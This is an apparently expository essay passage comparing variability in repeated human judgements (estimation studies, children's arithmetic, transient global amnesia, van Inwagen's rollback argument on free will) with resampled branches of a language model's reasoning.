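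Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that the delay works because people forget their first estimate and the knowledge they used to make it. If so, an immediate second guess stays close to the first partly because the person remembers the first one. However, a person's other experiences over three weeks could also change them in ways that move the guess.

Even if a person completely forgot their first guess, the errors in their two guesses would still be related. Someone who thinks the United States has few airports will probably guess too low both times. Branches from a prefix that contains a wrong count can share an error in the same way.

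The second guess was less accurate than the first in all four groups, which also suggests that it isn't a fresh draw, because two draws from the same distribution would be equally accurate on average. Accuracy may have dropped because people were asked for a different answer and so couldn't repeat the number they thought most likely. A resampled model, however, can repeat an answer as often as its probabilities allow.

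### Assuming that the first answer was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a different second answer without waiting. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Afterwards, 51 simply estimated the dates again. The other 50 could see their first estimates and had to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether each date was too early or too late, and give a second estimate.

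Averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students with the special instructions and 0.3% for those who just estimated again. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date 13.6% of the time with the instructions and 7.9% without them, compared with 17.6% for estimates from two different people. Of the 50 students with the instructions, 12 did worse when they averaged.

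The two groups also had different incentives. Students with the instructions knew that only the better of their two estimates would count towards a prize, which might have encouraged bolder guesses. Herzog and Hertwig therefore gave the same incentive to 50 more students without the instructions, and averaging reduced their error by only 0.7%.

*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of the experiment, reports that the difference between the groups disappears under accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain across the 40 questions, which is zero if the student repeated their first date on more than half of them, even if averaging helped a lot on the others. The critique suggests that people may know when they can't improve on an answer and change it in those cases only when someone tells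 them to.

The experiment still shows that instructions can make people vary their answers more, whether or not the variety makes the average more accurate. It is less like a reset than Vul and Pashler's experiment, because the students could still see their first answer and had to argue against it. It is more like adding "But wait, let me think again" to a model's reasoning and letting the model continue with its earlier attempt still in context.

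People's answers also vary on tasks that don't involve numbers. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, participants did the same face-matching task three times in one session, and combining each person's decisions improved performance. The improvement would have been impossible if participants had always repeated their first decision.

### Children who solve the same problem differently

Numerical guesses reveal little about how a person reached them. Studies of children's arithmetic reveal more because researchers can often see or ask how a child solved a problem. A child adding 3 and 5 might count out both numbers on her fingers, start at 5 and count up three, or recall the answer from memory.

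Siegler and Campbell write that children often switch strategies from one occasion to the next, even a few minutes later. Willingham (2008), in *What Is Developmentally Appropriate Practice?*, cites this kind of variability as evidence that children don't develop in neat stages. In Siegler and Shrager's 1984 study of addition, preschoolers who were given the same problem on two successive days used different strategies roughly a third of the time.

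That figure is less simple than it looks. Suppose that a child chooses between two strategies with fixed probabilities q and 1 − q, independently on each day. The chance of a change is

2 × q × (1 − q)

which equals one third when q is about 79%. A child could therefore have a strong preference for one strategy and still change a third of the time. But the same rate would result if two-thirds of the children never changed and the rest learned a better strategy after the first day. The first explanation resembles resampling, while the second involves no random variation at all.

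The direction of the changes could help separate these explanations. If the probabilities were fixed, children would switch from finger counting to recall about as often as the reverse. If children were learning, more of the changes would be towards the more advanced strategy. Asking for the same sum on five or six days would also help, because a child who had learned a better strategy would tend to keep it, while one choosing at random would go back and forth.

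These studies show that the same person can approach the same problem in different ways, which a difference between two guesses can't establish. But they don't hold the child's state fixed. Solving the problem on Monday gives her practice for Tuesday, when she may also be more tired or less patient. Even if her mental state completely determined her strategy, she could change strategies overnight because her state had changed.

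### Patients who ask the same questions again

Transient global amnesia comes closer to removing the memory of the previous attempt. During an attack, a person suddenly stops forming lasting memories. According to a German Society of Neurology guideline, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. An attack lasts six to eight hours on average and at most 24. Patients stay awake, know who they are and can drive or cook, but they repeatedly ask about the time and what is going on. *Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a clinical review, notes that their language, calculation and reasoning remain intact.

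*Clinical Features, Diagnostic Criteria and Possible Variants of TGA* (Larner, 2022) reproduces Fisher and Adams's classic case of transient global amnesia (TGA). A 67-year-old man had just given two journalists an accurate interview about events 33 years earlier. As they left, he turned to his family, looking puzzled, and asked who the visitors were and what they were doing there. For the next hour or more, he kept asking similar questions, including whether his family saw anything wrong with him. When someone answered one question, he moved on to another, but after a minute or so of silence he began the same set again.

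The man's state differed between these rounds of questions, so they weren't branches from one saved state. They resembled branches because he was in much the same situation each time, couldn't remember the last round and produced nearly the same thoughts again. Larner writes that implicit memory, which affects behaviour without conscious recall, appears to remain intact during attacks, so an earlier round could still influence a later one. Patients are often anxious, and anxiety can persist or grow after they forget its cause. Attacks also impair memories from before they began, so the patient doesn't return to his ordinary state with only the last few minutes missing.

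Case reports also contain little information about how much the questions varied. The man's relatives noticed that he repeated himself, but nobody counted the rounds or recorded the exact words and order. Fisher and Adams describe the questions as only "somewhat similar". Doctors diagnose the condition partly by repetition, so reports may overrepresent patients who repeat themselves a lot. Most researchers use diagnostic criteria that require a witness for most of the attack. The neurologists Hodges and Warlow reviewed 153 cases of sudden amnesia and excluded 14 because nobody had witnessed the attack.

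Patients' repeated questions are poor evidence that thinking repeats, because almost anyone who suddenly couldn't explain where they were would ask what was happening, just as almost anyone solving the counting problem would start with the multiples of 4 or 6. Repeating an obvious question doesn't show that a patient would choose the same method for a hard problem or make the same decision in a dilemma.

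A doctor could investigate this by asking a willing patient for the same estimate every ten minutes during an attack. If the patient couldn't remember the earlier answers, the spread of the estimates would show how much they vary without conscious memory of the last one. Comparing it with the spread in the same patient after recovery would help show how much that memory matters. But implicit memory and changes in the patient's mood would prevent a full reset. Case reports suggest only that people who forget an attempt can return to much the same line of thought. They can't establish how often a person would reach each possible answer from the same starting point.

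### Replaying a decision from an identical past

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines a perfect reset to raise a problem for libertarianism about free will. Libertarians believe that people sometimes act freely, and that they couldn't if the past and the laws of nature determined everything they did. On most versions of this view, a person must be able to choose in more than one way given the same past.

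Hartman, in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, explains van Inwagen's rollback argument through the example of Alice, who has strong reasons both to lie and to tell the truth. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to the moment just before her choice and lets time run forward again, and does this many times. The argument goes as follows:

1. The past and the laws of nature don't determine Alice's choice, so in some replays she lies and in others she tells the truth.
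2. As the number of replays grows, the share of each choice settles at a particular value.
3. Someone who had watched hundreds of replays would conclude that the result of the next one was a matter of chance.
4. The original choice was no different from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too.
5. If a choice is merely a matter of chance, it isn't up to the person and isn't free.

In a passage quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, van Inwagen imagines replaying Alice's choice between lying and telling the truth. Counting the original choice, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after 100 replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after 1,000. Her character, beliefs and desires are the same every time, so they can't explain why she lied in one replay and told the truth in another. Van Inwagen still believes that people have free will, but he considers it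 a mystery how they could.

Pruss (2022) points out that the share of replays in which Alice lies needn't settle at an intermediate value, as van Inwagen expects it to. She could make the same choice every time, or the share could keep changing forever. If it never settled, it would be hard to say that Alice had any fixed chance of lying, and the comparison with a weighted coin would fail. If she told the truth every time, the choice wouldn't look random, though a finite number of replays couldn't prove that she would never lie. After 726 truths in a row, her chance of lying could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

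### Could the choice still be up to Alice?

Most replies accept that Alice's choices would vary but deny that this makes them unfree. Randolph Clarke, Meghan Griffith and Timothy O'Connor, among others, appeal to agent causation, the view that Alice herself, and not merely the events in her mind, causes her decision. O'Connor argues that causing a decision is already a form of control, so it's unclear what further control she could lack. But van Inwagen assumed in his argument that Alice has this power. Nothing about her before the decision explains why she used it to tell the truth in one replay and to lie in another, so his worry remains.

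Others, including Laura Ekstrom, John Martin Fischer and Christopher Franklin, defend Alice's freedom without appealing to agent causation. One way to develop this reply is to separate the meanings of "chance". An outcome can be unpredictable and have no determining cause without being an accident from the person's point of view. In each replay, Alice does what she decides to do, for her own reasons. Her reasons for honesty explain why she tells the truth, but not why she does so instead of lying. Hartman observes that this part of the debate ends in a clash of intuitions, because both sides accept the same description of the replays.

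Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, restates the problem in a way that depends less on intuitions about chance or luck. He asks how libertarians can distinguish an undetermined choice from an openly randomised result that nobody would call free. For example, if a device in Alice's brain decided between lying and honesty with a 30% chance of a lie, few people would say that the result was up to her. It isn't enough for libertarians to reply that an ordinary undetermined choice agrees with some of her reasons, because the device could also be limited to actions for which she has reasons.

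Another reply draws on Molinism, the view that there is a fact about what each person would freely do in every exact situation. If Alice would freely tell the truth in this one, she tells the truth in every replay. Hartman rejects this reply. He imagines situations that differ from Alice's only in some irrelevant detail of the distant past, such as a swerve of dust before the Big Bang. Each has its own fact about what she would do, and since she is torn, she would very probably lie in some of them. A viewer watching these situations side by side would see the same mixture of truths and lies, so the original worry would return.

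Some libertarians place the undetermined event earlier, during deliberation. Perhaps it is undetermined whether Alice remembers a promise, but once she does, she is certain to tell the truth. Replays from just before the choice would then always end the same way, while replays from before she remembered could differ. This resembles a reasoning trace in which branches sampled before a forking point disagree and branches sampled after it agree. But the problem of chance remains, because someone can still ask whether remembering the promise was up to her.

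### What the rollback shares with resampling

In both cases, the same starting point leads to different outcomes, and the starting point can't explain which one occurs. If seven of ten branches answer 33 and two answer 41, the prefix helps explain those proportions, but not why the fourth branch, rather than the fifth, forgot to subtract the overlap. Pruss's possibility that an outcome's share of the runs never settles doesn't arise for an ordinary language model with fixed settings, because the prefix fixes the probabilities of what follows, apart from rounding effects.

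The main difference is that God restores the whole universe, including anything in Alice's brain that might influence her choice, while a researcher restores the text but deliberately gives the sampler new random numbers. These numbers usually come from a program that calculates each one from the last. If the researcher also restored that program's state and controlled for rounding, the model would write the same branch again. Resampled branches can therefore differ even when every step on the computer is determined, so their variety is not evidence of the kind of indeterminism that libertarians need.

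A researcher can also turn off the sampler's randomness by setting the temperature to 0, without changing the model. Nobody has found a similar component in Alice that could be turned off without changing her reasons. If a libertarian said that such a component existed and made her choices, Shabo's comparison with an openly randomised result would apply directly.

The sampler's random draw affects some of a model's output more than the rest, though. It rarely matters when the model assigns one action a probability of 99.9%, but it determines the choice when the model assigns two actions 50% each.

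Nobody knows whether a person's thinking would vary if it were re-run from exactly the same state. The changing guesses and arithmetic strategies can't settle this, because the person's memory, mood or knowledge could have changed between attempts. Those changes could explain all the differences, even if a person in the same state would always think the same thing.
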